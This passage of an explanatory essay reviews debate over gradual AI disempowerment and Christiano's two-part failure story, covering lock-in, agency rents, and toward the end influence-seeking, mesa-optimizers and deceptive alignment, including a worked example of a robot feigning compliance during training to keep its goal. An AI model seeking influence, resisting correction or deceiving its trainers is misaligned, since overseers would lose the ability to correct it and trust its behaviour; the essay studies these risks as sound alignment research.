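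AI could create a deeper dependency, because people would also lose the skills needed to replace it. If AI systems did most of the work of doctors and lawyers, society would probably save money by closing most medical and law schools. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a similar loop in government, where institutions treat human deliberation as an expensive bottleneck and delegate more to AI. People then get less practice at making decisions and become less able to challenge the results, although they keep their votes and formal authority. Training could in principle prevent this, as when airlines pay for pilots to practise flying by hand, but a company under heavy competition might cut such training if its rivals did.

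The AI systems might become so good at producing reassuring results, and at persuading people, that few would want to change anything. They might also directly resist any change that would lower their scores.

How much AI systems resist a change of course depends on how general they are and how far ahead they plan. Clarke's example is a police system that minimises complaints by the end of each day. It has no reason to run a long campaign to convince the public that complaining is pointless, but it might offer better protection to people who don't complain. A more general system could cut funding for research into better AI, or undermine the leaders of a movement against it.

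Clarke also worried that AI systems interfering with a measurement would be harder to catch than humans doing it. Shah replied that researchers can inspect a neural network much more easily than a brain, so replacing one person with one AI system needn't make an organisation harder to understand. Replacing a whole institution with a single system might, but Shah thought that by then it would probably be far too late to prevent failure.

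In his summary of Clarke's post, Shah said that dependency and opposition captured his reasons for expecting lock-in, and that he considered competition, lobbying and ambiguity less important. This fits *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), which defines permanent disempowerment as people losing their influence and having no realistic way of ever restoring it. Competition, lobbying and ambiguity help explain why people would lose influence, but they are not enough to explain why people could never regain it.

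### Three precedents

Climate change illustrates the first three mechanisms. Electricity companies that stopped burning fossil fuels while others continued would have lost business. Clarke reports that five oil companies spent €251 million lobbying the EU from 2010 onwards. Clarke also reports that scientists did not reach a consensus on human-caused emissions until the 1990s.

Clarke acknowledges that the analogy doesn't hold for permanence, since physical changes to the climate, rather than dependency or opposition, make the damage irreversible. Climate change is also comparatively easy to measure, because scientists can track carbon dioxide and temperature directly. If people responded slowly even with good measurements, they might do worse with bad ones.

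Clarke's second precedent is the agricultural revolution, which arguably made life worse for thousands of years. Farmers seem to have had poorer diets, more epidemics and harder physical work than hunter-gatherers, although researchers dispute some of this evidence. But farming supported larger populations, which displaced their neighbours. After some generations, a farming community could not easily return to foraging, because it had too many people to feed that way and had probably lost some of the skills.

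This is good evidence that competition and dependency can preserve a way of life that people might not have chosen. It is weaker evidence about losing control, since humans still ran the farming societies. Clarke notes that earlier economic revolutions needed human workers at most stages of production, whereas in Part I the economy could run without most of them.

New Zealand is the closest of the three. In 1769 the Māori were the only people there, and by 1872 the British had substantial influence over the country's future. Each tribe had good reason to trade land for guns and metal tools, because tribes without guns suffered devastating losses in the Musket Wars. But collectively the tribes were giving up the basis of an agricultural economy. By Clarke's figures, the British bought more than 30% of New Zealand in 1848 for about 225,000 New Zealand dollars in today's money.

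For a while the arrangement looked beneficial because trade made the Māori better off in absolute terms. Around 540 chiefs signed the Māori version of the Treaty of Waitangi, knowing that it would bring more settlers. Once the British had established themselves, they broke agreements about land use, confiscated more land under the New Zealand Settlements Act of 1863, and fought the New Zealand Wars.

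Shah thought this example fit surprisingly well with how he expected AI failure to happen. It shows how a series of sensible trades can leave one side unable to defend its interests. But the Māori did not create the British, and could not test them before they arrived or retrain them afterwards. AI developers start with all of those advantages. The British also wanted land for themselves, so the example supports a story about influence-seeking better than one about faulty measurements.

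Clarke called the three precedents far from decisive, and suggested looking for cases where the mechanisms had not led to lock-in. The ozone layer is one such case. Companies made money from the chemicals that damaged it, but in 1987 governments agreed to start phasing them out. Clarke also thought that faster damage from AI would make people more likely to notice the problem but leave them less time to fix it.

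### Does Part I need power-seeking AI?

Later, on the Alignment Forum, a reader argued that none of Clarke's mechanisms could turn misaligned AI into a permanent catastrophe unless the AI sought power. The reader saw no obvious reason for competition or ambiguity to get much worse over hundreds of years, and thought regulatory capture was mainly a problem of companies with bad values. Dependency on AI was tolerable as long as people could keep improving the AI they depended on. Social media would be hard to ban, for example, but YouTube had already changed its click-maximising recommendation algorithm to learn from human feedback too. The remaining mechanism was opposition from the AI systems, which is a form of power-seeking.

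Christiano largely agreed. He considered catastrophic versions of Part I a subset of misaligned power-seeking and wrote, "I think misaligned power-seeking is the main way the problem is locked in." He thought that without such power-seeking, a bias towards measurable goals might stop people from using AI to improve things like governance, but he compared this to the failures of the education system.

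This makes the two parts much less separate than they look in the 2019 essay. A police system that blocks a survey to keep its complaint count low is seeking influence, even if only to protect its score. The remaining difference is mostly in what training produced.

Flattering chatbots can mislead people without seeking power, but Christiano's clarification concerns why people could not recover afterwards.

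### Institutions that no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) offers a different explanation of why the loss of control would be permanent. It argues that people influence the economy, culture and the state explicitly, through actions such as voting and choosing what to buy, and implicitly, because these systems need people to function. A government that needs taxpayers, clerks and soldiers has to keep enough of them reasonably healthy and cooperative, whatever its leaders want.

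AI could weaken both kinds of control by replacing human labour and thinking. An unpopular government with automated police and tax revenue from automated businesses would have less to fear from a strike. Where institutions already reward things that are bad for people, AI systems may pursue those rewards more aggressively. Kulveit and colleagues also expect a loss of control in one area to cause losses in others, because economic power shapes culture and politics, and culture affects how people vote and spend.

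Clarke worried about people becoming dependent on AI. Kulveit and colleagues worry that institutions will no longer need people, who would then lose much of the bargaining power they could use to correct a mistake. This could happen even if AI systems understand their instructions and don't seek power for themselves. In comments on the paper, Kulveit said that the convincing versions of the argument still hold if AI does what its developers want and handles conflicts between their wishes tolerably well.

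The economist Tyler Cowen was unconvinced. In Marginal Revolution's *Gradual Empowerment?* (2025), he called this one of the smarter arguments he had seen, but asked when humans had ever been in control. He also saw no real argument that enough AI systems would collude against people. He pointed out that one person has almost no bargaining power against a society united against them, but this rarely leads to exploitation because societies don't unite that way. He expected AI ownership to be fairly decentralised, with plenty of checks and balances.

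Cowen's question about control is a good one, because losing influence matters less if people never had much of it. His point about collusion seems weaker, because Kulveit and colleagues describe separate institutions each replacing people for their own reasons, and competition between them could speed this up.

### Would AI advisers prevent it?

Another critic argued that the problem would not be existential if each AI system were well aligned with the person it served. People could ask their AI advisers where a proposed system of government would lead, and reject any that would leave them powerless. Shareholders and politicians want to keep their power, so they would have a selfish reason to ask even if nobody coordinated.

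Kulveit replied that chief executives and prime ministers are often constrained by the institutions they nominally lead, and end up serving those institutions. He imagined an adviser who would confirm that people were on course to lose their influence and that only massive government reform would help, but then refuse to assist with anything that might destabilise the government.

A defender of the paper offered a simple model in which two teams of humans and AI systems compete and the more powerful one survives. Team A tells its AI to maximise the team's power. Team B does the same, but insists that its humans stay in charge. The defender expected Team A to win and its humans to lose control.

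The critic answered that an aligned AI could compete just as hard for Team B and still let humans decide how to use the winnings. Keeping people alive would be cheap, since feeding everyone costs around 1% of world output. Solving alignment might delay Team B, but only once. Suppose Team B is equally likely to be anywhere from three months behind Team A to three months ahead, and spends one month on alignment with a 50% chance of success. It then has a one in three chance of finishing first and a one in six chance of winning with aligned AI. If alignment were already solved, Team B would avoid the delay and win half the time.

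The result is very different if human control causes continuing losses. A single 2% loss in Team B's size relative to Team A barely matters, but if Team B loses 2% every month, after five years it is only about 30% as large. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether keeping humans in charge causes a one-time loss or a continuing one, and neither side had evidence that settled it.

*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) models how relying on an adviser could itself reduce someone's control. It defines disempowerment as:

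*what the person could have achieved alone − what they can expect to achieve while using the adviser*

The model measures outcomes by the person's original goals. Under its assumptions, as the adviser's influence grows, people who ignore its advice can secure less for themselves, even if their goals haven't changed. An outside limit on the adviser's influence also limits this loss, and a benevolent adviser can offset it. The model therefore gives a reason not to depend on a single adviser, but it doesn't show that good advice would fail.

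### Would people resist?

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, the researcher Tom Davidson argued that the convincing versions of the story depend on misaligned AI or on a few people concentrating power. He guessed that the remaining versions were a tenth as likely as catastrophe from either of those causes. He disagreed that handing decisions to AI is always a loss, since humans are often selfish and incompetent and aligned AI might serve people better. He also asked why people couldn't respond to the problems as they emerged.

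Kulveit used the British monarchy to show how formal power can become empty. Officials still collect taxes in the king's name, but the king no longer has much say in how the government spends them. A commenter replied that the monarchy did not lose its power quietly. Charles I fought Parliament and was executed, James II was deposed, and later kings gave up power knowing what had happened to other monarchs. On this reading, the example suggests that powerful people do notice when they are losing control, although Charles I could not prevent the loss.

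Jedlička (2026) makes a broader version of this objection in *Why do we need social singularity?*. He argues that gradual scenarios include feedback that worsens the problem but omit feedback that would slow it down, so society in them slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He thinks people would react to what they expected AI to do, possibly with major social conflict, well before AI could do it. Different countries might also adopt AI at different speeds.

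This is a fair criticism of any account that treats the decline as automatic, but opposition has to be effective to change course. Christiano allows for large populist movements and expects them to be poorly directed, because few people would understand what had gone wrong.

### Can anyone measure the loss?

Better measurements could make a gradual loss easier to notice. Sharma and colleagues looked for individual harms in conversations with Claude, which they distinguish from the more permanent and structural loss that Kulveit and colleagues describe. They suggest that competition could link the two. People will probably compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with independent AI systems. If those teams are more productive, they could succeed economically even if their decisions don't reflect their human members' values.

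*Memetic Capture* (2026) proposes an index of human influence over culture. It combines how much cultural content AI produces, how much humans oversee recommendations, how much of their social time people spend with other people, and how diverse AI-generated culture is compared with human culture. Oversight counts toward the score only if a person has the authority to override an algorithm's recommendations and does so at more than a minimum rate.

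An index like this could give critics the concrete evidence that Clarke expected them to lack, but it would also be another proxy subject to Goodhart's law. A company could reach the minimum override rate by having staff reverse recommendations that hardly anyone would have seen.

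## Is the first part a catastrophe at all?

People who permanently lose influence in Part I might still live longer and more comfortable lives than anyone does today. Readers have therefore disagreed about how bad Part I is, and some have doubted that it describes a catastrophe.

Christiano gave his clearest answer when he was interviewed for *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* (Carlier and Davidson, 2020). He said that AI probably still increases people's absolute wealth, and that they end up worse off in absolute terms only if they come into conflict with AI systems, for instance in a war or a race for scarce resources. He compared this to the rise of China, which makes Americans better off as long as the two countries don't fight. In his account, people lose their share of influence over the future because humans, once the only superpower, now have a competitor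 in AI.

People could become richer while losing influence. Suppose the economy grows a hundredfold while the human share of it falls from 100% to 5%. People would then be five times richer but have a twentieth of the control. They would be poorer than today only if their share fell below 1%.

Carlier and Davidson were unsure why people should care about their share of influence rather than how much they have. Their best guess was that resources are finite, so a smaller share eventually means a smaller amount. In the example, growth more than makes up for the smaller share, but it can't forever. Once people and AI systems have divided up everything within reach, a 5% share leaves people with a twentieth of what they could have had.

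Wealth is also an awkward measure, because wealth on paper is one of Christiano's examples of a goal that is easy to measure. A fivefold rise in measured income could be one of the misleading numbers Part I describes, so it doesn't show whether people's lives have improved.

### Good lives or miserable ones?

In a comment on Grue_Slinky's critique, Rohin Shah described the world he imagined if Part I happened without turning into Part II. Everyone alive would lead a great life, still with room for love, honour and justice, but people wouldn't have much control over the future. Moment to moment, this would be better than the present. Shah still considered it an enormous loss on the "total view", which judges a future by adding up all the good in it, because people would miss out on more than 99% of the future's potential value.

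Shah added that he had recently mentioned this picture to about six people, all at least interested in AI safety, and none of them shared it. They found Part I convincing, but pictured a world that was worse than the present from moment to moment. Ben Pace's 2020 summary of the discussion describes such a world, where incomes, health statistics and approval of Congress all go up while crime continues and people's lives are miserable. People don't find out because they have no independent way to check what the AI systems report.

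The essay partly supports both readings, since people get richer "for a while" but companies come to rely on extortion and theft. Carlier and Davidson thought wording like this suggested that things would get worse in absolute terms, and that this was a reasonable reading before Christiano clarified what he meant.

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, apparently read it that way too. He told Carlier and Davidson that people have used more proxies and optimised them more heavily since the industrial revolution, yet things have kept getting better. This is a good reason to doubt Pace's version. It is less relevant to Shah's, because humans had no competitors for power during that time, so their progress is weak evidence about who will have influence once AI systems do most of the work.

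Christiano described something between the two versions in a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan on the podcast AXRP. He imagined someone who is very rich on paper and gives instructions to subordinates, but nothing ever happens, and the person can't work out why or whom to hold accountable. Someone like this could be comfortable and still have no way to get anything done. This was Christiano's default picture of failure, because he expected that if people failed, they wouldn't be pushing back very hard.

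Christiano also told Filan that he doesn't draw a sharp line between catastrophes and lesser losses, and usually thinks about how much of humanity's potential we can expect to lose. He guessed that misalignment makes the future 10% or 20% worse in expectation, after allowing for the chance that people succeed in dealing with it. If they failed as badly as possible, he thought the loss would be close to 100%, though the outcome would probably not be quite as bad as a barren Earth. By this standard, Part I could be a catastrophe even if nobody ended up worse off than today.

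### Has it already happened?

In a comment on Christiano's essay, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read blog about AI, asked whether Part I described a future catastrophe or just current events. He thought problems of this kind were already quite bad before machine learning, which had since made them much worse. He saw little ability left in civilisation to achieve anything that people can't measure over a short period. He asked what anyone should do next if this had already happened.

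If Mowshowitz is right, the present offers some evidence about how bad Part I would be. People already live with misleading targets, and Garfinkel would say their lives have kept improving. But people still do most of the work that keeps society running. In Part I, AI systems do it, which makes mistakes harder to reverse for the reasons Clarke gave. We also can't learn much from the present about Shah's version, since most of the loss he has in mind would occur in a future that people could still influence today.

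Mowshowitz accepted in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* (Mowshowitz, 2025) that a future outside human control could in principle be good for humans and their values. But he thought this would be very hard to arrange, and that the chances looked especially terrible if people lost control unintentionally. Davidson's case for letting AI make decisions, in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, conflicts with this less than it seems, because he means a deliberate handover to aligned systems.

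### Would people survive?

Donald Hobson, commenting on Clarke's post, expected Part I to end in extinction. He argued that if an AI system optimises almost any easily measured goal hard enough, it eventually produces a world nothing like the present one. A law enforcement system might start with education programmes and cuts in lead pollution, but he saw no sharp line between these and rewiring people's brains so that they always obey the law. A system for curing cancer might get rid of the disease by getting rid of humans, and one for predicting the weather might freeze the Earth into a perfectly predictable block of ice.

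Hobson thought that human survival is a very specific outcome that happens only if an AI system is aiming for it. In his view, once AI systems are far more capable than people, the atoms in people's bodies would be worth more to them than anything people could offer in trade. He later added that he was describing the end state, and that humans could still be around for a period before it, possibly for decades, while things go wrong as Christiano describes.

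Christiano had already given a reason to doubt this in 2019. He thought developers could probably build systems that really avoid killing people, because "are the robots killing people?" is fairly easy to check. He saw inner misalignment, which belongs to Part II, as the only reason to worry about AI killing everyone. The makers of Hobson's cancer system, for example, would have plenty of chances during training to penalise plans that involve killing the patient.

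This reply addresses obvious killing better than a slow decline. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment* with Kulveit, described one way such a decline could happen in an interview with Rob Wiblin of the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours. The resources that support one human might instead run millions of virtual beings that seem more sympathetic and morally superior. People might then come to think it irresponsible to keep a "legacy human" around. In that case, the low cost of feeding everyone might not be enough to protect them.

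### Clarke's four degrees of severity

Clarke noticed this confusion about how bad Part I would be and set out four possibilities. Two of them refer to the "cosmic endowment", which is all the matter and energy people could eventually use if they spread through space. The last column of the table below adds who would have reason to call each outcome a catastrophe.

| Compared with today | What happens to people | Who would call it a catastrophe |
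|---|---|---|
| Much worse | They become vastly less powerful than AI systems and slowly go extinct, as some insects do today | Almost anyone who values human survival |
| Worse | AI cures disease and ageing, but people have no real freedom or understanding and spend their lives in addictive, unrewarding virtual realities | Anyone who thinks a good life needs more than health and safety |
| Better | They keep some influence, but their values are one force among many and they can use only 1% of the cosmic endowment | Mainly people who think that most value lies in the far future |
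| Much better | They lead fairly worthwhile lives, helped by AI systems whose proxies people corrected along the way, but don't use the whole cosmic endowment | Only people who think this, and only if the unused part is large |

Clarke thought Christiano had something like the third possibility in mind, but didn't see why it was the most likely one.

Whether even the first possibility would be bad depends partly on values. Some philosophers hold that an outcome can only be bad if it is bad for somebody. On that view, it matters a lot whether humanity dies out because AI systems take what people need to live or because each generation lives well and has fewer children. Whether the second possibility would be bad depends on what makes a life go well. Someone in a virtual world might get whatever they want at each moment, so it is hard to explain what is wrong with their life if being well off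 means getting what you want. This difficulty doesn't arise if freedom or knowledge also makes a life go better.

Whether the third possibility is a catastrophe depends mostly on how much one values the far future. Someone who cares mainly about people alive now, and perhaps their grandchildren, should consider it a success. To see it as a catastrophe, they would have to compare it with what people could have achieved and think that value keeps rising in proportion to resources. On that view, a world that uses 1% of the cosmic endowment has only 1% of the possible value.

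That second assumption makes a big difference. Suppose the endowment is 10²⁰ times as large as the resources people use today, or 20 tenfold increases. If value rises in proportion to resources, people who get only 1% of the endowment lose 99% of the possible value. If each tenfold increase adds the same amount of value, they miss only the last two increases and lose 10% of the possible gain. A 10% loss would still be very large, but few people would compare it to extinction.

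Another objection to the third possibility doesn't depend on how many people live in the distant future. Someone who thinks people have a right to govern themselves could object to losing that right, just as they could object to colonial rule even if everyone in the colony had become rich. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* similarly treats permanent disempowerment as an existential outcome separate from extinction, one that could happen even if people survive and prosper. But its definition requires a loss of *meaningful* influence over civilisation's long-term direction. It is hard to say whether people in Clarke's third possibility have lost that, since their values still count for something.

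Clarke suggested looking at past cases to estimate how bad Part I would be, and gave two examples. One was CompStat, a system US police departments use to track crime and police activity, which affects officers' pay and promotion. It made cities much safer at first, but then encouraged officers to under-report crime and to target people of the same race and age as known offenders. One year, reported crime in New York was down 80%, while officers said in interviews that the real fall was about 40%. Clarke got these claims from a podcast, and thought cities might have been safer without CompStat, since police had introduced many other successful reforms at the same time.

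His milder example was the pressure on academics to publish. It does some harm to research, but a lot of important work still gets done, and it isn't obvious that a better system exists. The damage done by measurable targets can therefore vary widely. Clarke noted that human institutions can limit the damage through checks and balances and common sense, which AI systems may lack.

He also pointed out that Part I could contribute to a catastrophe without being one. During a pandemic, for example, a health system that minimises deaths over the next few months might recommend a complete lockdown that causes more deaths in the long run.

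### Do the AI systems' own lives count?

In Clarke's third possibility, AI systems presumably use much of the remaining 99% of the cosmic endowment, and what they do with it could matter more than what people do with their 1%. One commenter under Christiano's essay similarly wrote that it really matters how much the AI systems are suffering or enjoying themselves on their own terms.

If value rises in proportion to resources, a short formula shows how much depends on this. Let *v* be the value that AI systems produce with a given amount of resources, as a fraction of what people would have produced with it. The share of the possible value that the world achieves is then:

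*0.01 + 0.99 × v*

If the AI systems feel nothing and make nothing of value, *v* is 0 and the future has 1% of the value it could have had. If their lives are half as valuable as the ones people would have created, *v* is 0.5 and the total is 50.5%. If their existence is slightly bad, with *v* at −0.1, the total is −8.9%, worse than an empty universe.

Shah therefore assumes that the AI systems produce almost nothing worth having when he puts the loss at more than 99%. Christiano's remark that complete failure would be a bit better than a barren Earth suggests that *v* is slightly above 0. Neither defended a figure for *v* in these exchanges, and nobody knows how to measure it.

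### Hanson's objection

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, doubted that Part I would make people worse off at all. In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (Hanson, 2019), he argued that Christiano was describing a problem economists have studied at length, in which a principal pays an agent to do something but can't see everything the agent knows and does. The agent may then earn an "agency rent", which is income beyond what it would take to get someone to do the job. The principal may also get less of what they wanted, which Hanson calls agency failure.

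Hanson could easily believe that these losses grow roughly in proportion to the activity. Suppose a client gets 80 out of a possible 100 from an adviser, while 10 goes to the adviser as rent and 10 is wasted. Doubling the activity would double both losses, but the client would get 160. Hanson thought Christiano was predicting something very different, in which more capable agents take so much that their principals end up far worse off than before.

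Hanson listed many things that economists have found make agents harder to manage, such as hidden actions, noisy information about results, impatience, and easy coordination among agents, but intelligence wasn't one of them. Economists usually assume that agents are perfectly rational, which Hanson described as infinitely smart, and their models typically still produce modest rents. He imagined a twelve-year-old monarch who needs help managing a kingdom. He thought it far from obvious that the child would do worse with a more capable adviser, and suspected the opposite. He said that anyone who thinks AI agents are radically different should have to explain why.

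### How an agency rent arises

A made-up example shows where a rent comes from and what limits it. A city hires an agent to run a project. The city can see whether the project succeeds, but not whether the agent works hard. Working hard costs the agent 3 and raises the chance of success from 0.5 to 0.8. The agent has no savings, so the city can't fine it for failure and can only offer a bonus for success.

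With a bonus of *b*, an agent who works hard expects to gain 0.8*b* − 3, and one who shirks expects 0.5*b*. Working hard is at least as good as shirking if 0.3*b* ≥ 3, so the bonus must be at least 10. With a bonus of 10, an agent who works hard expects to receive 8, which leaves a rent of 5 after subtracting 3 for the effort. If the city could see how hard the agent worked, it could pay 3 for hard work and nothing for shirking, and there would be no rent.

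Now suppose that the agent succeeds with probability 0.7 even when it shirks, perhaps because it is able enough to do well without trying. Success is then weaker evidence of effort, so the city has to offer a larger bonus for it. Working hard raises the chance of success by only 0.1, so the bonus must be 30. The agent expects to receive 24 and earns a rent of 21.

The city can avoid paying its able agent this rent by not offering the bonus. If success is worth 100 to the city, it expects to keep 80 − 24 = 56 with the bonus, and 70 if it pays nothing and lets the agent shirk. The bonus of 30 is only worth paying if success is worth more than 240. This supports Hanson's view, because a principal who understands the choices won't agree to a rent that costs more than the extra effort is worth.

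However, principals may not understand the choices. Carlier and Davidson searched for models in which the principal is less rational than the agent and found only two papers. Hanson's infinitely smart agents usually work for principals who are just as smart, so economists haven't really tested the case of the child monarch.

Carlier and Davidson also asked the economist Daniel Garrett about an AI system rewarded for reducing carbon dioxide. Its owner expects it to capture carbon and doesn't think of a chemical reaction that would also work but would indirectly kill everyone. Garrett said that economists can easily model this, and that they may pay it little attention because its conclusion is so obvious. He added that nobody should take their work to show that such outcomes can't happen. Carlier and Davidson were discussing sudden catastrophes caused by one AI system, but Part I has a milder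 version of the same problem whenever a city doesn't realise that its police can suppress reports.

### Ordinary rents and a shrinking share

Carlier and Davidson's main reply to Hanson was that Christiano's story doesn't need unusually large rents. Christiano told them that the problem is just that rents make AI systems collectively better off. They concluded that AI systems would earn typical rents and that most of the loss would come later, when the systems use their accumulated wealth to influence the future. They compared this to an employee who spends her wages on a gun and later shoots her employer. The shooting is terrible for the employer, but economists wouldn't count the harm as an agency rent.

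A simple model shows how small rents could add up. Suppose people start out owning all the world's capital, which earns 20% a year. AI systems take 5% of this income as rent, and people save half of what is left and spend the rest. The AI systems' capital also earns 20% a year, but they save everything they earn, including the rent, so their capital grows faster than people's. After 27 years, AI systems own slightly more than half of all capital. After 58 years, people own 5%, although they have about 190 times as much capital as they started with.

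The rent gives AI systems their first capital, but most of the shift happens because they are more willing to save than people are. If people also saved everything, they would still own about 62% after 58 years. The size of the rents may therefore matter less than what AI systems do with them, which fits Christiano's 2013 argument that the very long run favours whoever is most patient.

Hanson had mentioned a similar worry, that AI systems might earn more than humans, save their income and eventually control most capital, but he called it a well-known concern that wasn't Christiano's. After Christiano's clarification, the two concerns look close, though they still differ over where the money comes from. The owners of an AI system could take its ordinary wages, as slave owners took most of what slaves earned, and Hanson and Christiano agree that AI systems would instead get rich from rents.

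The reply to Hanson makes Part I more plausible, because a gradual loss of share doesn't require agents to ruin the people who hire them. But it also makes Part I less obviously terrible. Anyone who doesn't mind a smaller share of a much larger economy could accept everything Christiano told Carlier and Davidson and worry only about the possibility of conflict.

### Would AI agents earn rents?

An early version of Carlier and Davidson's post said that agents will inevitably extract some rents. The computer scientist Wei Dai questioned this. He thought agents should bid against each other for work until no rents were left. He pointed to a standard model with conflicting interests and imperfect monitoring in which the agent earns nothing extra, because the principal makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer. If rents appear only when there is too little competition, he asked, aren't they just monopoly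 profits?

Carlier and Davidson corrected the post to say that AI agents *could* get some rents and argued that competition is almost never perfect enough to remove them all. Dai replied that he still didn't know of a model that clearly showed why imperfect monitoring would lead to rents. They answered that a principal who could see everything would punish shirking, and referred him to a textbook.

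In the city example, the rent depends on the agent being unable to pay a fine. Suppose a rival offers to do the job for a bonus of 8 instead of 10. The city should refuse, because the rival would then gain 3.4 by working hard and 4 by shirking. Competition can't push the bonus below 10 without losing the effort the city is paying for. If agents had savings, though, they could compete by paying the city up to 5 for the job, and the rent would disappear. The city could also pay 5 for success and charge 5 for failure, which would leave a hard-working agent with no rent on average. Dai was therefore right that hidden effort isn't enough to create a rent.

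It is unclear how this applies to AI. Carlier and Davidson note that complex and opaque tasks tend to produce larger rents, and that agents might need rewards other than wages, such as extra computing power. AI systems are also easy to copy, which could increase competition. But copies of one model would presumably all be tempted to shirk in the same way, so a principal would need a choice between different models to benefit much from that competition.

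Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, describe what a supervisor can't see when it delegates work to AI agents. Each agent works from its own limited window of text, its internal calculations are hard to interpret, and it may reveal only some of its reasoning. All of this makes rents more likely. But Rauba and colleagues also suggest using tools that economists developed for human agents, including better monitoring and rewards based on results, so the comparison doesn't only support Christiano.

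Carlier and Davidson argued that economists' models are too brittle and limited to support many conclusions about AI. Hanson replied that people have made this complaint about economic theory thousands of times. Real principals are often unaware of what their agents can do, he added, so economists would have had every reason to include this in their models if leaving it out had kept them from explaining a lot of real problems. He also denied calling the research strong evidence against very high rents, since he had only said who should have to make the argument.

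That seems fair for very high rents, and Carlier and Davidson conceded that a sudden catastrophe would be a big departure from past experience. The argument is weaker against ordinary rents, which economists would expect when monitoring is poor and agents can't pay for their failures.

Hanson also thought that even if AI agents turned out to be unusually hard to manage, it was too early to work on the problem because people knew so little about what the agents would be like. This argument is much weaker now that people delegate a great deal of work to AI agents and can test how they behave. A comment under Hanson's post mentions one early test, *Of Models and Tin-Men* (Phelps and Ranson, 2023), which gave language models a simple online shopping task and found that agents based on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 overrode the objectives of the person they were shopping for.

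This is evidence of conflicting goals, but not of rents that an AI system could build up. Carlier and Davidson point out that some systems will be switched off after they finish a task, which limits what they can keep. People would lose their share of the future to ordinary rents only if AI systems could keep what they gained and were inclined to use it.

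## Why might training produce systems that seek influence?

Part II begins with patterns that expand their own influence, such as organisms, corrupt bureaucrats and companies obsessed with growth. Christiano thinks they can come to dominate a large system unless competition or a deliberate effort holds them back, and that machine learning could produce more of them. *What failure looks like* gives the reason in a few sentences, which amount to the following argument:

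1. Training tries out a huge number of policies and keeps the ones that score well on the training objective.
2. If AI keeps improving, some of these policies will understand the world in detail and adapt their behaviour to reach goals.
3. Some of the policies that understand the world this well will want influence.
4. A policy that wants influence will try to score well, because people give responsibility to systems that score well and change or discard the rest.
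5. The score therefore can't distinguish such a policy from one that simply does the task.

If all five steps hold, developers could deploy an influence-seeking system without seeing any sign of it in the training results. How often this would happen depends mostly on the third step, where Christiano writes "I don't know".

Christiano is worried because a wide variety of goals would lead a system to seek influence, while the goal its developers intended is a narrow target. He is reassured because training changes successful policies gradually, so a system might already be doing roughly the right thing before it is sophisticated enough to score well by seeking influence.

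Christiano then qualifies this reassurance. If a system becomes that sophisticated while its idea of the intended goal is still imperfect, he thinks training could raise its score just as well by making it slightly more influence-seeking as by improving that idea. He considered it possible, though less likely, that training would produce influence-seekers almost every time, even if developers made a concerted effort to prevent it.

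One reader found the argument circular because training adjusts a system according to its score, and they saw no reason it should matter that a high score also brings influence. Another commenter replied with the example of a policy whose very long-term goal is to get paperclips. The policy could reason that it needs a low loss (a measure of error) during training to get paperclips later. Gradient descent, the usual training method, would then keep the policy because its loss is low, without ever having to favour influence or paperclips. This answers the charge of circularity, but it assumes the policy already has a long-term goal, and most of the later debate is about where that goal would come from.

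### Two routes to influence-seeking

A system could seek influence to achieve a goal that people gave it. If city officials tell a system to reduce crime, for example, the system might work out that controlling the city's budget would help.

In a comment on Christiano's essay, John Maxwell tested this idea against a video of an AI system playing a boat-racing game. The system was rewarded for power-ups, so it kept collecting them and never finished the race properly. Maxwell pointed out that a system seeking as many power-ups as possible would benefit from people leaving the simulation on. He reasoned that if looking well behaved were the best way to gain influence, the system should have finished the race to fool them.

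One could object that the boat knew nothing about its supervisors, but Maxwell didn't think this mattered. He argued that even if the boat's model of the world included a simulated supervisor, manipulating that supervisor wouldn't produce any simulated power-ups. He compared it to a yacht race, where sabotaging the rival boats in a computer model wouldn't help the billionaire Larry Ellison win the real race.

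Maxwell's point applies well to systems that plan only within a simulated world, but less to systems that plan in the real world, where the people who can switch them off are part of the environment. Training also gave the boat no incentive to finish the race, because its reward counted power-ups. A boat that gave up power-ups to impress its supervisors would have scored worse, and training would have changed it.

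Christiano replied that he was more concerned about influence-seeking that emerges through selection inside the training process, and through randomness at the lowest level. Training tries many policies, and those that happen to seek influence survive because they score well, even if nobody specified a goal that makes influence useful.

### Learned optimization

Three months after Christiano's essay, Hubinger and colleagues (2019) gave a more detailed account of this second possibility in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They call the training process the base optimizer and any optimizer it produces a mesa-optimizer. A mesa-optimizer chooses the behaviour that best serves its own goal. The base optimizer selects the system whose behaviour scores best on the training objective, so a mesa-optimizer's goal affects its score only through its behaviour.

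Many goals can fit the same training results. In one example, pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and nothing else turns it on. A system whose goal is to press the button and a system whose goal is to have the lamp on will both press the button as often as they can. They would behave differently only in a different setting, such as a room where the lamp also has a wall switch.

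Neither of these systems is deceiving anyone. For "deceptive alignment", where a system acts as if it shares the training objective in order to protect a different goal, Hubinger and colleagues list three conditions:

- The system's goal extends beyond the next time training changes it.
- The system understands that training is selecting it for some objective, and has some idea of what that objective is.
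- The system expects the threat of modification to go away eventually.

Some writers interpret Christiano's "influence-seeking systems" as deceptively aligned mesa-optimizers. This reading fits his reply to Maxwell, although his worry isn't limited to single networks.

A small example shows why a system might behave as its developers want during training even if it has a different goal. A robot moves around a three-by-three grid for five rounds. Its developers want it to go to corner A, but its goal is to reach corner B in as many rounds as possible. Training lasts for the first two rounds, and if the robot goes to B in either of them, training changes its goal to A. If it goes to B immediately, it reaches B only once, whereas if it goes to A twice, it keeps its goal and can go to B in all three remaining rounds.

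The robot knows that waiting will work. Suppose it instead thought it had a probability *p* of getting through training with its goal intact and then being free to act on it. Waiting would then give it 3*p* visits to B on average, so waiting would be better than going there immediately only if *p* were above one third.

### Would playing along protect a system's goal?

In *Scheming AIs* (2023), Joe Carlsmith, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, gave several reasons why this probability might be low. He uses "scheming" to mean doing well in training as part of a strategy to gain power later, for the system itself or for other AIs.

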